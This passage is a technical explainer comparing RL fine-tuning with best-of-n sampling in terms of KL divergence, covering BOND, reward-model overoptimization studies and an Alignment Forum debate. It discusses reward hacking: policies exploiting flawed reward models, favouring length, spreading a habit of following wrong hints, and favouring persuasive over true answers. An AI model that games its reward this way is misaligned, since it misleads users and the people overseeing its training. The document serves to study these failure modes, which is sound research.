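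Lambert argues that checkers are much harder to exploit than reward models, so training with a checker has less need for a penalty that keeps the policy near the text a reward model learned to judge. He notes that the developers of two recent Chinese models, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, left the penalty out. His own group tested it on TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe omits it.

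Developers still limit change, but they now focus on the gap between the model that generates the training data and the model that learns from it. When an agent takes twenty or more turns to finish a task, the model that generated the early turns may differ from the one that learns from them. Lambert says that this gap now causes more failures than distance from the starting model, and that in TMax the instabilities appeared in tasks with more than ten turns but not in those with fewer than five. Newer methods ignore tokens on which the two models disagree too much. This limits how far the model moves from one batch to the next, but not how far it can move over many batches.

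A run without a KL penalty may not load the reference model, as with Kimi K3. The dashboard then has no KL curve, so the distance has to be measured afterward with the procedure above. Even at 0.005 nats per token, a quarter of the rate in the earlier example, the KL divergence over a 6,000-token response is 30 nats.

### Where in a response the divergence falls

Most of the change comes from a minority of tokens, so a per-token average can look like a small change at every word. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-trained versions of it, one trained with DAPO and the other with SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe with tighter limits on change. On problems from AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, the DAPO version showed almost no difference from the pretrained model at more than 83% of token positions, and the SimpleRL version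 at more than 98%.

The team measured difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages each model's KL divergence from an even mixture of the two. Unlike KL, it stays finite under truncated sampling and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats. These properties make it good for locating changes but poor for adding them up. If the tuned model becomes certain of one token, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is close to 0.69 nats whether the base model gave that token a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion. The KL divergence is 6.9 nats in the first case and 20.7 in the second.

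Still, the KL divergence is always at least twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so we can estimate a rough minimum for it. In a 3,000-token response, 17% of positions is 510 tokens. If 150 of those had a Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.1, the team's threshold for high divergence, they would add at least 30 nats to the response's KL divergence. A model can therefore match its base at almost every position and still be tens of nats away from it.

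The changes tend to be largest at the start of a response, where the model chooses its approach, and they rise again slightly at the end, where it formats the answer and stops. The middle is much longer, so it may account for most of the total change. Individual responses vary a lot, with isolated large changes throughout. Digits and operators mostly stay the same. Connecting words and words that steer the reasoning change more often, but context matters more than the word itself. For example, "the" is among the most frequent words at high-divergence positions, but most of its occurrences hardly change.

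To test whether these positions matter, the team had the pretrained model write solutions but let the RL-trained model choose the token wherever the two disagreed strongly. With SimpleRL, changing an average of 38 tokens per response, under 4% of the text, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to above 25%, matching the RL-trained model. With DAPO, changing about 280 tokens raised accuracy from 8% to above 44%. In the reverse experiment, the pretrained model chose the token at such positions in the RL-trained model's solutions. This removed the gains with 29 changed tokens for SimpleRL and 173 for DAPO.

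Wherever the pretrained model chooses the token, these mixed policies are identical to it and add nothing to the KL divergence. The small shifts that RL makes at those positions therefore aren't needed for the higher accuracy, although they do add to the fine-tuned model's measured KL divergence. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, but the same pattern appeared on AIME 2025.

Even at the positions that changed most, the RL-trained model's top token was among the pretrained model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Huan and colleagues found a similarly small change from RL in Qwen3-14B. They ranked each token of a response by its probability under each model, and the rank differed on average by about 1 place after RL and 10.6 places after supervised fine-tuning. In one algebra problem, RL changed the rank of 15 tokens, while supervised fine-tuning changed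 the rank of 390.

But not every RL method changes so few positions. *Rebellious Student* (2026) compares GRPO with RLRT, which is designed to make models explore new ways of reasoning. GRPO stayed close to the base model at most positions, while RLRT had far more high-divergence positions. At those positions, RLRT was also more than ten times as likely as the other methods to turn a token with a base probability below 0.001 into a top choice. If such a token rises from 0.1% to 50%, that position adds at least 2.8 nats, so eleven such positions in a response are enough to reach 30 nats.

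## Why training gets far without drawing an astronomical number of samples

Reinforcement learning also relies on samples, but it draws relatively few. Ziegler and colleagues trained on two million responses, and Lambert's OLMo run used about one million, both spread over many prompts. Best-of-n needs 2.9 × 10¹³ samples to move the answers to a single prompt by 30 nats.

Training gets further than best-of-n sampling because each update changes the policy that generates the next batch. Best-of-n has to find a rare response in a single search, while training only has to find responses slightly better than the model's current ones. Once the model produces those routinely, the next improvement is no longer rare.

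### Ten rounds of best-of-16

Suppose a model learns to reproduce best-of-n's output distribution exactly, so one draw from the new model is as good as the best of n draws from the base policy. A draw from the new model then falls at or below percentile v of the base policy with probability vⁿ. The best of n draws from the new model falls at or below v only if all n draws do, which has probability (vⁿ)ⁿ = v^(n²).

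Suppose a policy has been trained to match best-of-n sampling from the base policy. Taking the best of n samples from this new policy gives the same distribution as best-of-n² sampling from the base policy, because the best of n group winners is also the best of all n² samples. After k rounds of such training, the policy exactly matches best-of-n^k sampling from the base policy. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) bases a training method on this identity.

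Ten rounds of best-of-16 use 160 samples per prompt and produce the same policy as best-of-16¹⁰, which would take about 1.1 × 10¹² samples per prompt in a single round. By the formula for best-of-n, that policy is up to 26.7 nats from the base. A single round of best-of-160 would reach up to 4.1 nats.

The table shows what it takes to reach 30 nats with rounds of different sizes.

| Samples per round | Rounds needed | Total samples per prompt |
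|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 90 |
| 3 | 29 | 87 |
| 16 | 12 | 192 |
| 64 | 8 | 512 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 |
| 2.9 × 10¹³ | 1 | 2.9 × 10¹³ |

With a fixed round size, the total number of samples grows in proportion to the distance instead of exponentially. Picking one of n responses still can't make any response more than n times as likely in a single round, but the density ratios multiply from one round to the next, so ten rounds of 16 responses allow a ratio of up to 16¹⁰.

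Producing one response of the quality reached after nine rounds of training would take 16⁹, or about 69 billion, draws from the base policy. The trained model produces one in a single draw because its weights retain what it learned in earlier rounds, and it no longer generates most of the kinds of responses that lost in them.

The argument assumes that the model learns each round exactly, but imperfect learning slows the process without stopping it. If the model learned only as much from each round of 16 samples as from a perfect round of best-of-4, ten rounds would still match best-of-4¹⁰, which takes about a million samples, and reach 12.9 nats.

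It also assumes that the reward still ranks responses correctly when they look nothing like the ones the model started with. The identity holds for any scorer, so with a flawed reward model, ten perfect rounds return what best-of-10¹² would return under the same flawed scores, which may be a bad response with a high score.

### Learning many small choices at once

Training can move a policy faster than exact imitation of best-of-n would. Suppose the quality of a response depends on 43 separate yes-or-no choices, the base policy gets each one right half the time, and the reward is the number of right choices. Only one response in 8.8 trillion has all 43 right, so a policy that always gets them all right is 29.8 nats from the base.

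The best of 16 draws gets about 27 of the 43 choices right, compared with an average of 21.5. The winners therefore get each choice right about 63% of the time, and suppose the model learns to make each choice independently at that rate. Over the next four rounds, the rate rises to about 76%, 87%, 95% and 99.7%. After five rounds and 80 samples per prompt, the model gets all 43 choices right about nine times in ten. It is then 29 nats from the base model, while five rounds of exact best-of-16 would reach only 12.9 nats.

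A model that learns by imitating the best samples exactly also copies their mistakes. A model that learns each choice separately combines the good parts of different samples. Real training probably falls somewhere in between, because a language model adjusts the probability of each token, but the right token often depends on earlier ones.

In the example, the model is 1.6 nats from the base after one round, 6.2 after two and 13.4 after three, so the distance grows roughly as the square of the number of rounds. Gao and colleagues found the same growth in RL runs without a KL penalty. They contrast RL, where each step modifies the policy left by the previous step, with best-of-n, which searches close to the initial policy.

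### Replacing the reward model along the way

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the text the reward model was trained on. The usual remedy is to collect new human comparisons of the current policy's responses, train a new reward model on them, and then continue training the policy. Gao and colleagues estimated how much this should help.

They measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence. In their RL runs with a single reward model, the gold reward followed

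R = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are fitted coefficients, and this β has nothing to do with the penalty weight. The first term is the gain from optimization, and the second is a loss that grows faster than the distance. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, with a new reward model each time. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Fresh reward models therefore add β·d·ln k to the gold reward. They do not reduce losses already included in α, such as the reward lost by selecting for random noise in the scores.

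Under the formula, the gold reward with one reward model peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With k reward models, it peaks at k times that distance, and so at k² times the KL divergence, and the peak is k times as high.

If training against one reward model is useful up to 10 nats, training against ten in succession would therefore give ten times the gain at 1,000 nats, which is hard to believe. Gao and colleagues expect the result to hold only up to some number of rounds. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up, and they left testing both assumptions to later work.

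Whether distances add across rounds depends on how the policy moves. In the example with 43 choices they nearly add, since d is 1.3, 2.5 and 3.7 after the first three rounds. Distances don't add for exact best-of-n, where three rounds of best-of-60,000, at 10 nats each, end 32 nats from the base. Adding distances would give 90 nats, but no round can add more than ln 60,000, or 11 nats.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

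Several methods put the clean case above into practice by training a model directly on the best-of-n distribution. Sessa and colleagues point out that, when repeated responses are rare, this distribution is a tilted policy. If v is a response's percentile, the density ratio n·vⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to exp((n − 1) ln v), so best-of-n is the optimum of KL-penalized training with reward ln v and penalty weight 1/(n − 1).

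This reward is −4.6 at the 1st percentile, −0.7 at the median and almost 0 at the 99th, so it mostly discourages bad responses. It depends only on how responses rank, so stretching the reward model's scale doesn't change it. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both properties make the reward harder to exploit.

A model can learn the best-of-n distribution by imitating the best response from each batch, but this tends to spread its probability too widely. It can also learn from the estimated percentiles of its own responses, but this tends to concentrate probability on too few of them. BOND combines the two methods. In tests on XSum, a summarization task, with a Google T5 model already fine-tuned on summaries, an equal mix brought the model close to best-of-8 by both measures, while imitation alone lagged behind on reward.

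To go beyond a fixed n, BOND uses a moving reference called the anchor. The model learns to match best-of-2 or best-of-4 sampling from the anchor, and every 1,000 steps the current model becomes the new anchor. On XSum, runs with a fixed reference and n of 4, 8 or 16 stopped improving, smallest n first, while runs with a moving anchor kept improving. At equal KL from the original model, the two kinds of run had nearly the same reward percentiles, as the n^k identity predicts.

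J-BOND, the practical version, draws only three responses per prompt at each step, one from the current model and two from the anchor. The model is trained to imitate the better of the two anchor responses. The model's own response gets a reward of −ln 16 if it scores below both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise. A median response scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(ln 16)/4 = ln 0.5, which is the log of its percentile.

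J-BOND moves its anchor slightly at every step, typically 2% of the way toward the current weights. On Gemma 7B, this gave the same reward as replacing the anchor every 50 steps, at a clearly lower KL divergence. The divergence rose linearly over training, as it does over repeated rounds of exact best-of-2. At equal KL divergence, J-BOND got more reward than REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm, with any of four penalty weights from 0.001 to 1. Google used J-BOND to train the Gemma 1.1 models.

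*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) trains a model only on its own responses, by minimizing the divergence of the new policy relative to best-of-n. In tests on controlled generation and summarization, best-of-n itself worked best, and the trained model came closest to it, ahead of models trained with the standard KL-penalized objective. In controlled generation, the trained model was also more often among those with the best available trade-off between reward and KL.

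Sessa and colleagues describe BoNBoN, a method by Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, as training the model to imitate the best response and also to prefer it to the worst, using pairs of the two.

### Spreading the cost over many prompts

The figure of 160 samples per prompt leaves out a difficulty, which is that each round of best-of-16 produces only one winner per prompt. That winner provides very little information about the whole best-of-16 distribution, and a model that fitted it perfectly would have memorized a single response.

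The method works because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. Winning responses to thousands of prompts might all include an arithmetic check or answer the question in the first sentence, and the model can learn such habits from a few samples per prompt. J-BOND's three responses per prompt give a very noisy signal about any one prompt, but each update uses 384 responses from a batch of 128 prompts.

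For example, Ziegler and colleagues' positive-sentiment model was 10 nats from its base policy, which was GPT-2 after further training on books. Best-of-n needs about 60,000 samples per prompt to move that far, so the two million responses in a training run would have covered only 33 prompts. The trained model moves that far on average across similar prompts, including new ones, and needs only one sample for each.

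### What else spreads under repeated selection

Training also changes things that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe these changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Let s be how strongly a response shows some trait, T the average of s over the model's responses, and ω the probability of a response after an update divided by its probability before. Then

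change in T = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × change in s)

The covariance is positive when the update favors responses that show the trait. The second term accounts for changes in a response's own score. It is zero for any trait that can be scored from the text alone, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

Small updates compound. If every update multiplies a trait's odds by 1.5, the trait rises from 1% of responses to over half in 12 updates. Starting from one response in a million, it takes 35 updates. To reach half with best-of-n would take about 69 draws per response starting from 1%, and about 693,000 starting from one in a million.

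Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, where they could calculate everything exactly. They rewarded only quality, but a trait with no effect on the reward still rose when it was positively correlated with quality and fell when it was negatively correlated.

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions using a GRPO-style method. Each prompt included a hint from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Each run used 12,800 responses, from 100 updates with 16 questions per update and eight responses per question. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the models ended up following almost every wrong hint in the evaluation. The Price equation closely tracked the change.

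Selecting separately on each prompt would have made the model follow wrong hints less often, because following a wrong hint never earned a reward. Following the hint did earn a reward on half or more of the questions, and the habit probably spread to the rest because all the prompts share the same weights. Sharing weights reduces the number of samples that training needs, but it can also spread a behavior to prompts where that behavior does harm.

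Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of misaligned behavior.

### When there is nothing to select

Compounding needs differences in reward. In GRPO, a group of answers that are all right or all wrong leaves nothing to reinforce.

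Selecting for correctness can't move a model past the ceiling that tied scores put on best-of-n, even with extra rounds. For a problem that the base policy solves a quarter of the time, that ceiling is 1.39 nats. The pretrained Qwen3-14B already solved 60% of MATH-500 before RL, yet Huan and colleagues' per-token figure implies that RL moved it about 30 nats over 360 tokens. Most of that distance probably comes from changes in wording and style that correct answers didn't require.

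The real obstacle is the opposite case, in which every answer is wrong. In the 43-choice example, suppose a checker rewards a response only when all 43 choices are right. With batches of 2,048 responses, the first success would take about 4.3 billion batches on average, the same total number of samples that plain sampling from the base policy needs. Until then every response gets the same reward, so training does not favor a response with 42 right choices over one with none.

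Rewarding partial progress lets training proceed in small steps again. Easier problems can also help, if training on them raises the model's success rate on the hard ones enough for a right answer to turn up. If no response to any prompt earns a reward, the first round has no successes to select, so later rounds have no gains to compound.

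## Comparing the two at equal distance and at equal reward

In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that RL moves a policy much further from the base policy, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n does to gain the same reward. But at the same proxy reward, the two methods had similar gold rewards. A policy that has moved further is therefore not necessarily better, and distance alone is a poor measure of how much a policy has been optimized or overoptimized.

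### A reward model in place of human judges

To measure overoptimization without paying for a large number of human judgments, Gao and colleagues used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. This model came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 models to follow instructions. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as better. They held back 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

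The base policies were GPT-3 models already trained on human-written examples of good answers. Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues optimized the policy against the proxies either with PPO and no KL penalty or with best-of-n for n up to 60,000. They tracked the gold reward as the policy moved away from its starting point.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" As scored by a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had the highest proxy and gold scores. Results for a single prompt can be this erratic, so Gao and colleagues fitted their formulas to averages over many prompts.

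### Where the gold reward peaks

For a small change to a policy, the reward grows in proportion to the size of the change and the KL divergence in proportion to its square. Reward plotted against d, the square root of the KL divergence, therefore starts out as roughly a straight line. The gain in gold reward, R, followed the formula from the previous section for RL and a similar one for best-of-n:

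best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the peak.

| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times that at the peak | 7.4 times that at the peak |

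If best-of-n peaks at 9 nats, or about 22,000 samples, then by its formula the gold reward would fall back to the base policy's level at 36 nats, which would take about 10¹⁶ samples. If RL peaks at 40 nats, it would lose its whole gain at about 296 nats, and an unpenalized training run can get that far. So even if the two methods were equally prone to collapse, we would see it only in training.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking at runs of up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. The formula then predicted the result of a run of 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats, well. The RL formula probably fails close to the base policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

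Larger reward models had a smaller β. For RL, α stayed about the same, so the gold reward peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help, but training on four times as many different comparisons did. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the one with 1.2 billion because it performed better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

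Gao and colleagues also tried RL with a KL penalty. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward, so it worked much like stopping the run early. This experiment doesn't support Lambert's claim that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### What RL's extra nats buy

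At the same KL divergence, the RL policies had gained less reward than best-of-n and had overoptimized less. Both effects appeared at larger divergences with RL. Gao and colleagues calculated best-of-n's divergence with a formula that gives only an upper bound, so the true difference between the methods could be larger.

RL and best-of-n look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. Early in training, RL needed a somewhat higher proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. Later, RL's gold reward peaked higher than best-of-n's.

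Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare how much different methods optimize a policy. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, targeted change could alter its behavior substantially and increase the divergence very little.

The chain rule makes the objection about irrelevant changes precise. Each response has one score, so the divergence splits into two parts:

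KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL between the two policies' distributions of scores + average KL between their choices among responses with the same score

Best-of-n selects responses only by score. Among responses with the same score, it keeps the base policy's relative probabilities, so the same-score part of the distance is zero. The same is true of the tilted policy. But a trained model can favor some responses over others with the same score. If it learns to open every answer with a phrase that the base policy used once in a thousand answers, this alone adds 6.9 nats, even if the phrase has no effect on the score.

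Some of RL's extra divergence is avoidable. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) tests a method called ABC, which spreads the reward model's score over the tokens of a response instead of giving it all at the end. At almost every KL divergence, ABC earned more reward than ordinary RLHF. The ordinary runs first moved too far from the base policy and then came partway back. The KL divergence needed to reach a given reward therefore depends on the training algorithm, even when the reward model is the same.

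### The most reward that a given distance can buy

Normally distributed rewards give a simple benchmark for how much reward a policy can gain at a given KL divergence. Suppose the base policy's rewards on a prompt have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying this distribution by exp(r/β), where β is now the penalty weight, moves its mean to 1/β and leaves its shape unchanged. The resulting tilted policy has a KL divergence of 1/(2β²) from the base policy. A gain of g standard deviations therefore requires g²/2 nats, and D nats allow a gain of √(2D). No policy with the same divergence has a higher expected reward than the tilted policy.

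Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that the same ceiling applies whenever the reward's tails under the base policy are no heavier than a normal distribution's. He stresses that the ceiling holds for any algorithm. Raising it requires a base policy with heavier-tailed rewards.

The ceiling is 2.4 standard deviations at 3 nats and 7.7 at 30 nats, so ten times the distance raises it only about threefold. The table compares the ceiling with the average gain from best-of-n when rewards are normal.

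| Samples | KL divergence (nats) | Highest possible gain | Gain from best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.52 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.44 | 3.24 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.47 | 4.27 |
| 2.9 × 10¹³ | 30 | 7.75 | 7.56 |

Best-of-n gets at least 93% of the possible gain in every row. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, in a simplified setting, that best-of-n comes close to the best KL-constrained policy as responses get longer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of responses instead of a fixed n. When the reward is a response's percentile, the KL divergence of best-of-Poisson is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same reward.

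The ideal solution to the KL-penalized RL objective is at least as efficient as best-of-n, so the objective does not explain why RL gets less reward per nat. The shortfall comes from what training does on the way to that solution, or from stopping before reaching it.

The benchmark becomes less reliable at large distances. A response with a reward 7.7 standard deviations above average would occur about once in 200 trillion draws from the base policy. Nobody can check whether rewards are still normally distributed that far out, and a real reward model may have a maximum score.

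It also describes only the reward being optimized. If proxy and gold rewards are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, selecting on the proxy raises the gold reward by half as many standard deviations as it raises the proxy, so more selection never lowers the gold reward. Gao and colleagues similarly note that when the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, some of the selection is wasted on noise, but more selection always raises the gold reward.

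Their gold reward did fall, so something else must have caused the drop. They mainly attribute it to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer improves the answer.

### Replications and revisions

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their gold reward model, trained on human preferences, had 7 billion. PPO overoptimized much as it had in the original. Best-of-n was harder to test, because 12,500 samples for each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours and reached a distance of only 8.4 nats. They struggled to see any overoptimization at that distance until they deliberately mislabeled 25%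 of the comparisons, which is about how often human judges disagree.

Their plots show most PPO runs at a KL divergence of up to 150, but this can't be compared with the 8.4 nats for best-of-n because they measured PPO with the k2 estimator, which averages half the squared log ratio. If they applied it to whole responses, a value of 150 would correspond to a log ratio of only about 17 nats.

Coste and colleagues also showed that overoptimization depends heavily on the scorer. They trained five proxy reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and used the lowest of the five scores. This stopped best-of-n from overoptimizing, and adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 was enough to stop PPO from doing so. With a single reward model, PPO required a weight of 0.2, which considerably reduced performance.

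The same rise and fall occurs in methods that have no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) and two related methods, which train a policy directly on pairs of better and worse responses. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew.

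Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted these results well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula. We therefore probably can't learn much about how training differs from selection from the use of ln d in one formula and d in the other.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. For M comparisons and normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation σ, they proved that

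gain in gold reward ≤ σ√(2 · min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that would be suitable answers to a given prompt. The KL part is the benchmark from above. The data part arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data can only help a policy to choose among those. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 1, the useful distance is at most 12.2 nats, and a smaller p lowers it further. A thousand times as much data adds only 6.9 nats.

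This limit depends on the strong assumption that a comparison provides no information about any response outside the pair. Real reward models learn general features of good answers, so they may be useful beyond the limit.

Still, the predicted growth with data fits experiments well. Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward grew roughly as √(ln M), although ln M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. Best-of-n and the tilted policy followed the same pattern.

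However, Aouad and colleagues approximated the tilted policy in these tests by reweighting 8,192 responses from the base policy, rather than by training a model. Their results support the view that selection and *ideal* training behave alike, but don't show how actual training behaves.

### Does training break correlations that selection keeps?

Buck wrote in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (Alignment Forum, December 2022) that RLHF didn't seem worse than prompting or filtering as a way to get a model to use its abilities helpfully. LawrenceC's remark about 30 nats comes from the comments on this post, where davidad had started an argument about filtering.

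Davidad argued that human raters make systematic mistakes. They may prefer an impressive made-up explanation to an honest "I don't know". In ordinary text, reasoning that looks careful tends to be correct, and a pretrained model preserves some of this correlation. RL pushes the model to break the correlation by rewarding the appearance alone. Filtering chooses among finished answers in which the correlation still holds, so a convincing answer is more likely to be correct.

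Another commenter, Erik Jenner, illustrated the difference with two correlated normal variables, X for the proxy reward and Y for the gold reward. If we draw 1,000 pairs and keep the one with the highest X, it will probably have a high Y too. We could instead change the distribution so that a typical draw has an equally high X. If the change only raises the average of X, Y doesn't improve.

However, raising X without raising Y requires a larger KL divergence. The best of 1,000 draws averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on X and, with a correlation of 0.5, 1.62 on Y. Moving both averages by those amounts takes 5.3 nats, while moving only the average of X takes 7.0. With a correlation of 0.9, moving only X takes 27.6 nats. A KL penalty therefore discourages training from moving one of two strongly correlated variables without the other.

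The extra divergence falls in the same-score part, which also includes harmless changes in wording. When an RL policy has moved many more nats than best-of-n for the same proxy reward, we can't tell from the number of nats alone whether the extra divergence comes from harmless rewording or from other changes.

Jenner's example depends on what training changes inside the model. He suspected that a model has partly separate mechanisms for producing true answers and for producing highly rated ones, so training could strengthen one without the other. But he said he was quite unsure what changes RLHF makes.

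Buck replied that the optimum of KL-penalized RL is the base policy reweighted by proxy score alone, so responses with a given proxy score have the same average gold reward as before. The reweighted policy therefore preserves correlations as filtering does, and davidad's argument applies only to the extent that real training misses this optimum. Buck wasn't fully satisfied with an answer that relied on the KL penalty. More broadly, he held that nobody can say which method does worse at a given reward without further assumptions about how proxy score and gold reward vary together.

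Sam Marks, with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, worked out a case in which training does miss the optimum. A model's output is a weighted mixture of three modules, with weights that add up to one. Module A makes the output both true and persuasive, B makes it only true, and C makes it only persuasive. The raters can measure only persuasiveness.

Suppose the modules' outputs average 1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the weights start out equal. The model then averages 1 for persuasiveness and 0.67 for truth. Training for persuasiveness puts all the weight on C, which raises persuasiveness to 2 and lowers truth to 0. Picking the most persuasive of about 36 outputs also raises persuasiveness to 2, but it raises truth to 1.17.

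Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, pointed out that no setting of this example model's weights would reproduce the filtered outputs. He argued that, with a KL penalty, training and filtering can give different results only because of a limit like this. The example therefore assumes that fine-tuning can only turn a few fixed abilities up or down. A network with billions of weights is much more flexible, so the effect is probably smaller in practice, but a real network can't represent every reweighting of its outputs either.

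Marks himself doubted that the example explains the overoptimization seen in RLHF, since best-of-n overoptimizes too. He also noted that filtering can require an impractical number of draws. If C's outputs averaged 5 instead of 2, finding one output as persuasive as the trained model's average would take about ten billion draws.

Gao and colleagues' experiment is some evidence against davidad's view. They used no KL penalty, so their RL runs weren't constrained to approximate the tilted policy, yet at equal proxy reward RL and best-of-n had similar gold rewards. Most of the extra distance that RL moved the model therefore seems not to have lowered the gold reward.

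Buck mentioned this result in the thread but doubted that it would change anyone's view of the long term. The gap that worried davidad was between raters' approval of an answer and what a research group with unlimited time would conclude about it. Gao and colleagues' gold reward model had learned from raters, so their experiment couldn't measure that gap, which they list as a limitation.

Coste and colleagues' sample answers show that training can also cause failures that selection is unlikely to produce. One prompt asked for the airport closest to Seattle. The PPO model trained against a single reward model named the right airport, then repeatedly said that it was a major hub for a variety of airlines. The best of 12,500 samples was a single sentence that also named the right airport but added an irrelevant claim about flights from San Francisco. The reward model had apparently learned to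 favor length. PPO could keep lengthening the answers, while best-of-n was limited to the lengths that the base policy writes.

Jenner also suggested that filtering may only seem safer because people never filter hard enough to get answers that raters like as much as a fine-tuned model's. Strong enough filtering can break the correlation between high ratings and good answers. For instance, if the answers that look best to raters are simple and false, the top-rated answers will be bad however we find them. davidad expected that some of the highest-rated answers would also be among the most useful, but a filter that uses only the ratings can't pick those out. The results of strong filtering therefore depend on how common good answers are among those with the very highest ratings.

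### One bad sentence in a million

LawrenceC gave an example in which filtering does better than even ideal KL-penalized training. A model can write a million normal sentences, all equally likely, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100. It can also write one adversarial sentence, which the reward model mistakenly scores at 100,000.

If we keep only sentences with a reward above 99, about 10,000 normal ones remain, along with the adversarial one. Filtering therefore returns the adversarial sentence about once in 10,000 tries. The normal sentences it returns have an average reward of 99.5. The filtered policy is 4.6 nats from the base.

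With KL-penalized RL, almost no penalty weight gives a good result. At β = 10,000, the tilted policy writes the adversarial sentence 2% of the time, and the average reward of its normal sentences has risen only from 50 to 50.08. At β = 5,000, it writes the adversarial sentence 99.8% of the time. If we choose β so that the policy is 4.6 nats from the base, the same distance as the filtered policy, it writes the adversarial sentence 38% of the time.

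The filter is safer because it ignores how far a reward exceeds the threshold. It makes every sentence that passes, including the adversarial one, only about 100 times as likely as before. The tilted policy uses the size of the reward, so one enormous error in the reward outweighs everything else. Best-of-n also ignores the size of the reward and uses only the ranking, but it offers less protection as n grows. With a million draws, it picks the adversarial sentence 63% of the time.

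The example works only if the reward model's errors have an extremely heavy tail and training can find the sentence. A real run would have to sample that sentence at least once, or reach it through similar sentences that also score well.

Changing the reward removes most of the difference. LawrenceC mentioned clipping, which caps the reward. With a cap of 100 and β = 1, the tilted policy's normal sentences have an average reward of 99, and it writes the adversarial sentence once in 10,000 tries, as often as the filter does. Training on percentiles, as BOND does, has a similar effect, because a percentile cannot exceed 1, however large the error.

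## Deciding whether sampling can replace fine-tuning

Sampling can replace fine-tuning if the base model gives good enough answers often enough, there is a way to pick out those answers while the model is in use, and the extra samples take less compute than a training run. Long tasks need separate treatment because the chances of success at each step multiply, so even a modest chance of failure per step can make success on the whole task very unlikely.

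### How rare a good enough answer is

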